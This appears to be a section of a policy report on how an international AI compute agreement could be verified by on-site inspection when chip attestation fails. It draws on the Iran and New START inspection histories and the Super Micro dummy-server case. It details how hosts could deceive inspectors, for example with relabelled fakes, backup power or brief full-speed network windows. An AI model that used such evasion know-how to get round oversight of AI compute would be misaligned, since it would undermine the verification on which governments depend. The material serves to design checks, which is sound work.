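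Bean and colleagues estimate confidence in a single method by multiplying the confidence in each of its parts. A camera therefore adds no confidence if nobody can authenticate its recordings, however clear the pictures are. For several methods, they take a weighted average. If three equally important methods each give 90% confidence and one fails completely, the total falls to 60%. The average is crude, since adding a mediocre camera to a good one would also lower it, and Bean and colleagues call it a significant simplification.

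The IAEA's practice is stricter. When it protects the same material with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, it treats continuity of knowledge as lost if either one fails. The parties to an AI agreement would have to choose between this rule and graded confidence. Under the IAEA's rule, every failure of attestation would require a full re-check of the affected sites, even if the network taps were still working. With graded confidence, the parties could rely on the remaining layers for a while, but they would have to agree how much confidence was enough.

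Re-checking works well for stored uranium. Suppose a camera over a pool of used reactor fuel fails for ten days. Inspectors count the fuel assemblies, read their serial numbers and measure the radiation from a random sample. If everything is there, they know that none of it is in a secret workshop, and they do not need to find out what happened during the ten days.

Inspectors can recount chips after a delay, but they cannot recount computations. A chip that worked on a forbidden model for ten days looks the same afterwards, and someone can take a copy of the model out of the building while leaving the original in place. By counting all 50,000 chips, inspectors could confirm that none is missing, but not whether the chips had spent any of the 12 million chip-hours available in those ten days on forbidden work.

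Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with underground waste stores. After the operator fills in the tunnels, nobody can measure the fuel again. Bean and colleagues expect inspectors to rely mainly on watching the entrance and on seismic sensors that would detect digging. If those failed, inspectors could not compensate by recounting the fuel. A finished computation cannot be measured afterwards either, so evidence about it has to come from devices that were working while it ran.

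How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly someone could cheat. Bean and colleagues suggest checking at least twice in the time a violation would take, so a uranium diversion that needs twelve months calls for a check every six. By the same rule, a training run that would take a year on 4,000 chips also needs a check every six months, and the same run on 49,000 chips needs one about every two weeks. This works only if each check can reveal what has happened since the last one. Inspectors might learn this from working attestation with signed logs, but they cannot learn it by looking at the racks.

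### The gap in Iran

In Iran, nuclear inspectors first lost their monitoring equipment and later their access. The 2015 nuclear deal had given the IAEA cameras, electronic seals and automatic monitors well beyond what Iran's basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021. The equipment stayed in place for over a year, but the agency could not access the recordings. According to Crisis Group, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board during this period that confidence in continuity of knowledge had declined and had recently fallen much further.

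In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran over the unexplained uranium particles, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other devices. That November the agency warned that any new baseline would take a long time to establish and would remain uncertain, more so the longer the gap in monitoring lasted.

Inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment plants under the basic agreement. They verified uranium stocks in May 2025 and were at two of the three plants on 10 and 11 June. For three years, these visits replaced much of the lost monitoring of uranium. They also let inspectors count the more than 20,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) installed in the plants. But since February 2021 inspectors had been unable to enter the workshops that made centrifuges, so they did not know how many others Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

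This is perhaps the closest precedent for using inspectors in place of broken equipment. The inspectors kept track of material at the sites they could enter, but not of production elsewhere. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with secretly made or imported chips.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the agency stopped its inspections at once. The United States joined the attacks later in the month. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

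The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. This more highly enriched material contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, which could be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure of 25 kg each. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month, so a check was already overdue by late July 2025.

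The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate, but called for urgent action on enriched uranium. Two months later, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explained that Iran's reports and the agency's own checks could re-establish how much enriched uranium there was. Iran would have to say where the uranium was and let inspectors measure it.

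Iran did neither for the bombed sites. After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, it let inspectors into some undamaged facilities but refused access to others despite 14 days' notice. It ended the Cairo agreement in November after another critical Board resolution. By February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to enter. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

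The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), could give no information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. The Bushehr power plant, which inspectors had just visited, was the only site they reached in that reporting period. Later that month Grossi said inspectors would eventually return to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*).

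They had not done so by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented a return to the bombed sites and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had argued in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable.

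If inspectors got in tomorrow, they might still account for most of the uranium, provided Iran cooperated and none of it was buried out of reach. Inspectors of AI chips would learn much less after 17 months. In that time, 49,000 H100s could have completed 17 consecutive training runs of the size Shavit calculated, and counting the chips would not reveal those runs.

### When a crisis stops inspections too

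The United States and Russia paused their strategic arms inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and both expected to resume them. Meanwhile, they continued to exchange data and notify each other when they moved missiles. This left both sides in a fairly comfortable position, because earlier inspections had given them some reason to trust these reports.

The United States tried to restart New START inspections in August 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and come under heavy sanctions. Russia closed its sites to American teams, saying that flight restrictions and visa problems would put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending data and most notifications. The United States then withheld its own. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February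 2026.

Each country could still count the other's missile silos and submarines from space, but satellites could not show how many warheads were on a missile, which inspectors used to check on site. If an AI agreement lost both attestation and inspection, satellites could similarly show the buildings and their cooling equipment but not the workloads inside.

Both histories make it risky to assume that inspection and technical monitoring will fail independently. Suppose attestation failures and a host shutting inspectors out each happen in one year out of ten. Both would happen in the same year about once a century if they are unrelated, but could do so as often as once a decade if the same political crises cause both.

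Inspectors' access therefore depends heavily on why the check failed. When a university team finds a flaw during a calm period, both governments have lost something they wanted and have a reason to let inspectors in. A government that disconnects the monitoring equipment in a dispute, as Iran did, may keep admitting inspectors for some years, but on its own terms. If it later shut them out, it might also refuse to switch off the chips that nobody could check, although other governments could see from abroad whether a large site was still giving off heat.

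## What inspectors do at a data centre, how they can be deceived and what they may see

Inspectors at a data centre have a few days to find out whether the machines are the ones the operator declared, whether they work and how they are connected. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 a group of smugglers prepared thousands of fake servers to pass checks of this kind. Inspectors could catch such fakes by testing the equipment more thoroughly, but they would also learn more about the host state's computing, so the host might refuse.

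### The visit, step by step

Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald describe part of such a visit in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026), which proposes ways to check that exported American chips stay where the US government allowed them to go. The inspectors in their proposals would look for missing chips by checking documents, people and serial numbers. To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors would also have to trace cables, read power meters, send parts to a laboratory and interview staff.

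| Step | Who already does it | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Get site plans and serial-number lists | Some foreign data centres must keep inventory logs under US rules | Sending the list and a rack map before every visit |
| Confirm who the hosts are | Any secure site checks identities | Comparing hosts with names sent in advance |
| Choose racks at random on the spot | Nuclear inspectors sample at random | Doing so in AI halls |
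| Match serial numbers | US officials and server companies | Doing so for an international agreement |
| Test that machines work | Data-centre engineers | Making it part of an inspection |
| Trace cabling | Data-centre engineers | Making it part of an inspection |
| Read power and cooling | Operators | Letting inspectors take their own readings |
| Take samples for a laboratory | Chemical and nuclear inspectors | Sampling chips and network parts |
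| Interview staff | UN inspectors in Iraq did | Interviewing data-centre staff |
| Record discrepancies | All inspectorates | A standard report and database for AI sites |

Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as established, meaning that somebody already does it, and rate its effectiveness as high. The effectiveness rating is based on their own judgement rather than tests, and it seems generous for a visit that only matches serial numbers.

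Before the visit, the operator sends a list of its chips by serial number, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The chip list is the most important, because inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which ones to expect. US export records are a poor substitute because they show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not what is at a site today. Without a good list, inspectors can still catch a crude lie, for example if the building is too small for the chips that should be in it.

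At the gate, inspectors compare the people they meet with the names they received. They should then draw the racks to inspect at random inside the hall, because a host that knew the choice a few hours in advance could move machines that would pass inspection into those racks. In a hall with 200 racks, for example, the inspectors and the host could each write down a number from 1 to 200 without seeing the other's, then add the two and subtract 200 if the total is higher than 200. If either side picks at random, the other cannot control the result. The host can therefore make sure that the inspectors do not choose a rack because of a rumour about what it was running.

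Inspectors should spread their checks over many racks. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, with 72 in each rack, and 14 racks contain only fakes. If inspectors check every chip in four racks, they have about a 4% chance of reaching one of the 14. If they check one chip in each of 300 racks, they have about a 97% chance, for almost the same number of checks.

A matching serial number shows only that somebody put the right number on the machine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming some of the matches with attestation from a chip that is switched on. This would be a sensible second check in ordinary times, but it is unavailable in a surge. They also recommend probing the equipment to see that it works, but don't specify a method.

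In one possible test, inspectors disconnect a server from the network and have one of its chips multiply two tables of random numbers, each with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can do in a few seconds. An ordinary desktop processor, at 10¹² operations a second, would need more than half an hour. The inspectors copy the answer to their own drive and recalculate 100 randomly chosen entries, which takes a laptop almost no time. If the chip had skipped a tenth of the work, they would almost certainly notice.

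This test does not depend on the chip's keys, so it still works after attestation has failed. It shows that the server contains something about as fast as the declared chip, though not which chip it is. The host would have to interrupt the server's work and let foreign inspectors load a program onto it. It would probably want to read the program first.

An engineer traces the cabling by picking a socket on the site plan, following the cable and checking that it ends where the plan shows. This is slow in a crowded cable tray. If the operator agrees to the interruption, unplugging one end and seeing which light goes out at the other can be quicker.

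Inspectors then read the hall's electricity meter and compare the reading with what the declared machines should use. They can check the meter against the cooling system, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Cooling water that flows at 240 litres a second and comes out 10°C warmer than it went in is removing about 10 megawatts of heat. A host that altered the meter to hide some machines would also have to falsify the water's flow or temperature readings.

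Inspectors would take a few chips, network parts and sensors to a laboratory in sealed bags that both sides have signed. They could select chips in pairs and leave one of each pair with the host, much as chemical inspectors leave the host part of a liquid sample. The laboratory might find a crude alteration but, as explained earlier, could not show that the chips still in use are unaltered.

Interviews work best when inspectors ask about routine details they can check. They might ask two technicians separately who replaced the boards in row 12 last month and compare the answers with the maintenance log. Managers may have coached the staff, and employees at a state-controlled site may be afraid to speak. Matching answers therefore prove little, but inspectors can follow up any contradiction.

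Finally, inspectors in Avellar and Grunewald's scheme take photographs marked with the time and place, save screenshots of the matching inventory records and write a report. The report lists the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next.

Inspectors can test some explanations with simple arithmetic. In an earlier example, an operator said that 600 missing chips were away for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so 600 away at once would be suspicious. Inspectors would have good reason to ask for the repair records, but they would not have proof that the operator was lying, because other sites may have much higher failure rates.

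### The Super Micro case

The best-documented attempt to deceive inspectors of AI hardware involves servers that Super Micro, a California company, builds around Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, names three defendants: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

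Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming that it would use them itself. They allege that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, which US law did not allow without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China from sales between late April and mid-May 2025. If a server with eight chips cost $400,000, that would be about 10,200 chips, more than twice the 4,000 that Shavit calculated for a very large training run lasting a year.

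Super Micro's compliance staff held up some shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

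For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working physical copies of the real ones. The real servers had already gone to China. In December, the US Commerce Department sent an official to check the same buyer's purchases. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

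Sun also made false statements to the official during the inspection, according to the indictment. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say whether the auditors or the official believed what they saw.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). As of June 2026, Liaw's trial was due to start in March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

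On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced charges against a third man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of conspiring with them to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant, and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, after an internal investigation, the company had dismissed some employees for breaking company policy.

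### What would have exposed the fakes

An inspector who checks servers by eye compares their appearance with a list. In this case, the people under inspection allegedly controlled both, using copies that looked like the real servers, stickers with the right numbers and matching papers. An honest and careful inspector could have checked every box in the warehouse and found nothing wrong.

Several of the steps listed earlier would not have helped much. Choosing boxes at random makes no difference if every box contains a convincing fake, and photographs would only have recorded the fakes. The glitter labels that Harack and colleagues describe work only if someone establishes that a machine is real before labelling it. If auditors had labelled the fakes in August, the official would have found the same fakes with the same glitter in December.

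The most reliable way to detect fake servers in a warehouse is to switch some of the machines on. If half are fakes, testing seven at random gives a better than 99% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need a suitable power supply and perhaps an hour or two for each server, which is inconvenient in a warehouse but not difficult. They couldn't detect the fakes from power and cooling readings, because real servers don't use electricity while boxed either.

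Two easier steps might also have worked. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for signs of tampering, and heating the glue with a hair dryer may leave some. They also recommend checking the hosts' credentials against the names sent in advance, which could have exposed the false legal assistant. Beyond these recommendations, inspectors could ask for the building's security footage from the week before the visit, if the host does not control the cameras.

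A running data centre is much harder to fake than a warehouse. The operator would need dummies with working lights and fans, heaters to use the right amount of power, and genuine chips somewhere to respond to the inspectors' tests. But a government has far more money than a group of smugglers. It also controls the police and perhaps the power company, so inspectors would have fewer independent people to ask.

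A state might use dummies to hide that it had moved chips to a secret site. It would not need them to use declared chips for a forbidden run, because the real machines could stay in place and pass every authenticity test.

Another alleged scheme involved no fake hardware. Companies must send staff to check a buyer's premises before selling it more than eight high-end AI servers, according to the Taiwanese prosecutors' document in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*. Focus Taiwan reported that, according to prosecutors, one buyer claimed it would put 130 servers in a data centre that lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them, and the accused hid the shortfall. Two of the accused took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre without telling them that the buyer had never leased enough space there, and one of them then reported the inspection as complete, according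 to The Next Web (2026).

The visitors in Taiwan saw a real data centre, and counting its racks would not have revealed the problem. An inspector could have found it by comparing the power the servers needed with the power the buyer had leased. If each server used about 14 kilowatts, 130 would need about 1.8 megawatts, plus cooling. The inspector could have asked the data centre's owner, rather than the buyer, how much power and space the buyer had leased.

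Both cases suggest that inspectors should test what the machines do and get at least some of their records from people the host does not control. These checks need more time and access than looking at serial numbers, but inspectors learn much more about the site from them.

### What else inspectors learn

A cryptographic check can confirm a fact while disclosing very little else. A program's fingerprint is often only 32 bytes long, however large the program is, and nobody can reconstruct the program from it. An on-site inspection discloses more, because an engineer who has come to trace cables also sees the make of the switches, the number of empty racks and the place where power enters the building. A surge of 190 visits by teams of eight would give inspectors 1,520 opportunities to see such things.

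The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, as Daley recounts in an August 2026 article. A state will not accept limits unless it can see that its rival is complying. But the access it needs may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war, so even a compliant rival has a reason to refuse access. The problem is worst when states cannot see enough from outside, and when the same buildings contain both permitted and forbidden activities.

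A surge could make this worse. Suppose one state needs at least 100 visits a year to be confident that its rival is complying, and the rival will tolerate up to 150. They can agree on any number in that range. If attestation then fails, the first state may need 400 visits. The rival's secrets are as valuable as before, so it may still tolerate only 150. In that case no number satisfies both states, and they can't maintain the agreement by inspection alone.

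The rival might accept more visits for a few months to save an agreement it values, and this is probably the best reason to expect a surge to be possible. But inspectors will still know what they saw after attestation is restored, so the rival permanently gives up some of its secrets for a few months of reassurance.

How much the visits reveal depends on the technology. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missiles in fixed silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look unlike anything else, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many commercial secrets. A data centre is somewhere in between, because its size and power use are visible from outside but one cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and a military programme.

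Some of the most useful inspection steps also reveal the most sensitive information. The cabling shows how an AI company organises its training, which may be among its most valuable secrets. Power and cooling readings show how much spare capacity the site has and whether a single fault or precise missile strike could shut it down. Serial numbers reveal much less, but the Super Micro case is a reason not to rely on them alone.

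If both states inspect each other, each will learn something, but one may lose more than the other. The state with better chips or training methods gives away more than it gains. The state with fewer sites may be more worried about revealing their vulnerabilities.

### How better analysis increases the risk

Daley argues that new technology such as satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can let states check more with fewer visits, but that the same tools can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the host handed it over.

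Even attestation would reveal some information over time. Repeated statements about total chip use might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and the pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine such data with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and records of hardware purchases to estimate when a new model will be ready.

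A surge would produce far more material. If inspectors took one photograph per check, 300 checks at each of 190 sites would produce 57,000 photographs. A few human analysts would struggle to study them all closely. An AI system could search every one for manufacturing dates, unusual components and signs of recent repairs, then compare the results across the country.

The inspecting state can also keep the photographs and analyse them again years later with future systems, so a sensible host will judge each photograph by the most that anyone might ever learn from it. Because that is hard to estimate, the host's security officials will tend to assume the worst.

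Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. The host provides less data because it fears what analysts might infer from it. The inspecting state then becomes less certain that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up the loop because, although it helps the inspecting state detect violations, it also makes the host more reluctant to hand over data.

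This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is. It may be weaker for secrets that soon go out of date. A host might not mind much if analysts later work out the details of a particular chip or training method, because those could be out of date within two years, but the layout of a building and its power supply may stay the same for decades.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The parties would design each check so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else. The host could verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The inspectors' promise to ignore what they see would not be enough. The parties would also test how much someone could learn by asking the same question many times or combining the answers with other data.

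Filtering what inspectors learn could be fairly easy for serial numbers. Inspectors could scan them with a simple device, examined by both sides, that shows only whether each number matches the registry. At the end of the visit, the host could keep the device or watch inspectors destroy its memory. It is much harder to filter what an experienced engineer notices while walking through a hall. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and says it is conjecture that monitoring of advanced AI computing could be filtered well enough against a hostile state.

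### The rules for managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors already have detailed rules, called managed access, for inspecting a site while protecting the host's secrets. The host and the inspectors agree to limit what the inspectors may see in a way that still lets them answer the question that brought them there.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a challenge inspection begins with a briefing. The host gives the team a map drawn to scale and can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan showing where they want to go, and the two sides negotiate the details. The host chooses the entrances and exits. Inside, it may:

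- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of areas inside a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

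The fifth of these is random selective access. Inspectors might, for example, be free to enter any 10 of 100 similar buildings. The host knows that most of its secrets will stay hidden, but it does not know which buildings the inspectors will choose, so it cannot safely hide a violation in any of them.

In return, the host must allow as much access as it can, and may not use these protections to hide a violation. If it covers something or keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

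Declared chemical plants can have standing agreements that settle these limits in advance and give inspectors free access within them. Similar agreements would suit a surge, because 48 teams could not each spend days negotiating the limits. The parties could write one for every large data centre while attestation was still working.

The rules for challenge inspections are untested in a real case, and they give a dishonest host useful excuses. Chang allegedly controlled auditors' access to hide that the servers were gone, and a government could do something similar in the name of national security. The main protection against this is the host's duty to provide other proof, so inspectors should record a covered rack without such proof as a discrepancy.

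### Managed access in one hall

Suppose a hall contains 200 racks with 72 chips each. Companies use 190 racks to train permitted models and answer customers' questions, and the host's military uses the other ten. The parties have agreed to limit the size of training runs. Attestation has failed, so a team of inspectors arrives.

The host logs off the screens, hides customers' names and puts opaque covers over the ten military racks. It leads the inspectors in through one door and along an agreed route. The inspectors choose 20 of the other 190 racks by the random draw, open them, compare serial numbers and test a few machines. They also trace the cables leaving every rack, including the covered ones, and take a reading of the hall's power supply.

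| Part of the hall | What the host hides | What it shows | What inspectors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 chosen racks | Customers' names, data and programs | Chips, serial numbers and a short test | The machines are genuine and present |
| The other 170 open racks | Their interiors | The outside and all cables that leave them | Probably genuine, if the draw was fair |
| The ten military racks | Everything inside | Power use and the ends of every cable | Whether they could join a larger run |
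| Power and cooling | The site's emergency plans and supply routes | Total use for the hall | Whether the total fits the declared machines |
| Screens and control software | All of it | Nothing | Nothing about the workload |

The covered racks are the easier problem. They have room for about 720 chips, far fewer than the 4,000 that Shavit's very large run would need for a year. If no fast cable connects them to other racks, they could not have contributed much to such a run. Inspectors can check the cables without learning what the military does with the racks, because the host could lift the bottom of each cover to show where the cables go. Inspectors would still need to check, perhaps from the racks' size and power use, that they were not unusually large or full of faster chips.

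Small exemptions could add up, however. Ten covered racks in each of 100 halls would hold 72,000 chips in total, more than the 49,000 that could finish Shavit's run in a month. The limit on exempt computing power suggested earlier would therefore have to include covered racks, and inspectors would have to look for fast links between halls.

The 190 open racks are a greater worry. Their 13,680 chips could complete the same run in about three and a half months at full speed. Inspectors have shown that these chips are real, the serial numbers match and the cabling follows the plan. But if the plan allows the chips to work together so that the hall can train permitted models, these checks don't show whether the chips were training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

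The chemical rules are a poor guide for data centres. Staff at a chemical plant can cover computers and log off screens without hiding much of importance, because inspectors have come to look at tanks, pipes and chemicals. In a data centre, the suspected violation takes place inside the computers, so an AI agreement that copied the list of permitted protections would let the host conceal what inspectors needed to check.

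The host would still have a duty to provide other proof, and with working attestation it could do so by handing over a signed fingerprint of the program. Without attestation, it would have to rely on re-running recorded work or on letting inspectors read the code, which exposes some of the secrets that managed access is meant to protect.

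## Making sites easier to check and deciding when inspection is enough

Without attestation, inspectors have great difficulty finding out what a data centre is computing. The parties can make inspection easier by limiting what the data centre can do. For example, if the machines are off, inspectors only have to show that nobody has switched them on again, and need to know nothing about the code. Inspectors learn very few secrets this way, but the operator loses the use of its chips.

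A site could be in any of four states during a surge. The table is for a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At full speed, it could finish in about 15 days the very large training run that Shavit used in his calculations.

| State of the site | What inspectors must check | How often | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running normally | What the chips are computing | Constantly, or at least weekly | Little lost computing, but the most secrets exposed |
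| Running with restricted connections | The links between groups of chips | Cameras constantly, visits about weekly | Large training runs, and perhaps images and video |
| Switched off and sealed | That no chip has power | Meters and cameras constantly, visits about weekly | All use of the chips |
| Removed to guarded storage | That the right chips went in and none came out | Every rack on entry, then a sample about monthly | All use of the chips, plus transport, damage and reinstallation |

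The intervals follow the rule from nuclear inspection that inspectors should check at least twice in the time it takes to commit a violation. They are longer for stored chips because anyone who took the chips would have to install them somewhere else before using them.

Sites that are running normally are the hardest to check, and network taps are probably the best way to check them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the site's total price, or $10 million to $75 million for a $5 billion site. The taps would sample the traffic because there is too much to record completely. One suggestion in a discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, is to treat each cluster as an island when work is spread over several sites. The operator would have to be able to explain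 everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and could not predict which fibre the verifier would sample or when. If nobody installed taps before the failure, inspectors can only read code and re-run records that the operator may have forged.

### How to set a connection limit

The second state uses the pods of 128 chips described earlier. In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart work out how slow the links between pods should be, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the example:

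1. **Find what training needs.** After each batch of data, a pod sends out its gradients and receives the average from all the pods. With 405 billion gradients of two bytes each, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction. A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry about 131 gigabytes a second.
2. **Find what answering users needs.** A pod can read about 40,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second. At 17 bits per token, this takes 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training.
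3. **Allow for more economical training.** In some experiments, pods trained alone for 100 steps or more before they exchanged results. In others, researchers compressed the gradients more than a hundredfold. If the two methods work together, training might need 10,000 times less traffic, or 13 megabytes a second.
4. **Choose a limit between the two.** Scher and Thiergart suggest 125 kilobytes a second, which equals one megabit. That is enough for users' text, and about 100 times too slow for even the economical kind of training.

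Their limit is a thousand times lower than the one-gigabit link in the earlier rough calculation, mainly because of the third step. The limit is illustrative. It is based on public data about a 2024 model, and the experiments on training with less traffic mostly used much smaller models.

Under this limit, loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse those moments to exchange gradients, which would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. The result would probably be poor, because the pods would have trained alone for some 28,000 steps before each exchange, far more than the 500 steps in the experiments. Still, inspectors should watch the switch most closely when it allows full speed.

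A developer could also split a model by layers, so that each pod holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This needs less traffic than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods could process about 12.5 tokens a second under the one-megabit limit. Even if compression made this a hundred times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

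Whether pods of 128 chips are small enough depends on what the agreement forbids. A single pod would need about 31 years to finish Shavit's run. But some proposals would ban much smaller runs, of 10²⁴ operations. One pod could finish such a run in about three months if it used a faster, less precise number format and ran at half its top speed. An agreement that strict would therefore need smaller pods, which serve users less efficiently.

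Scher and Thiergart see two other weaknesses. A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough to bring a pod into a larger run, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The method also fails if training comes to consist mostly of generating text for the model to learn from, because isolated pods can do that at full speed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, already works partly like this. The limit may not last, but it only has to hold for a few months during a surge.

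The simplest version needs no new equipment, which also helps in a surge. Scher and Thiergart think plugging and unplugging cables would work, though they would not want to rely on it for long. Technicians could disconnect the fast cables between pods while inspectors watch, then reconnect them after the repair.

### Proving that machines are off

A zero reading on the grid meter does not prove that a data centre is off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether US officials could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. It reports that in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An operator could do the same on purpose to compute in secret.

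Backup power for a large run would be noticeable at some sites. The 4,000 H100s that could finish Shavit's run in a year need roughly 5.6 megawatts, including cooling. Diesel generators would burn about 36,000 litres a day, or about one tanker lorry's load. But a site with gas turbines and its own pipeline would not need fuel deliveries by lorry.

Inspectors should therefore start at the racks. They can have technicians unplug the power cables and lock the circuit breakers, then put seals on both. Meters on the grid connection, generators and batteries would show whether anyone had restored power, and thermal cameras would provide a second check. The building still needs some electricity for lights and cameras, but with its total supply limited to 100 kilowatts, it could run no more than about 70 H100s.

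Seals are useful after a long gap in inspections. Inspectors who reach a running site two weeks late may have missed the whole violation. If the violation happened at a sealed site, they would still find broken seals, which show that somebody had access to the machines, although not what the machines did.

The host's own law could delay a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the power to a dangerous AI system, and that if companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They were writing about domestic emergencies, but a US government that promised to switch off private data centres under an agreement might face similar obstacles. It would be wise to pass the necessary law before the agreement took effect.

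Switching the chips off is also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If they lose their value over four years, leaving them idle for four months wastes about $260 million, not counting lost income. By the earlier estimate, inspectors for a surge of 190 visits would cost about $11 million.

### Taking the chips away

Guarded storage suits long failures, such as one where the chips themselves need replacing. Our example site has about 1,400 racks, enough to fill 140 lorries. At the pace assumed earlier for a hurried operator, 100 people working around the clock would need a week to remove them, and reinstalling them would take at least as long.

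Inspectors have to test a sample of the machines before anyone unplugs them, because otherwise they might spend months guarding dummies like those in the Super Micro case. After the test, they need to watch the doors, check seals and occasionally recount the machines. The warehouse's power supply should be too small to run the chips.

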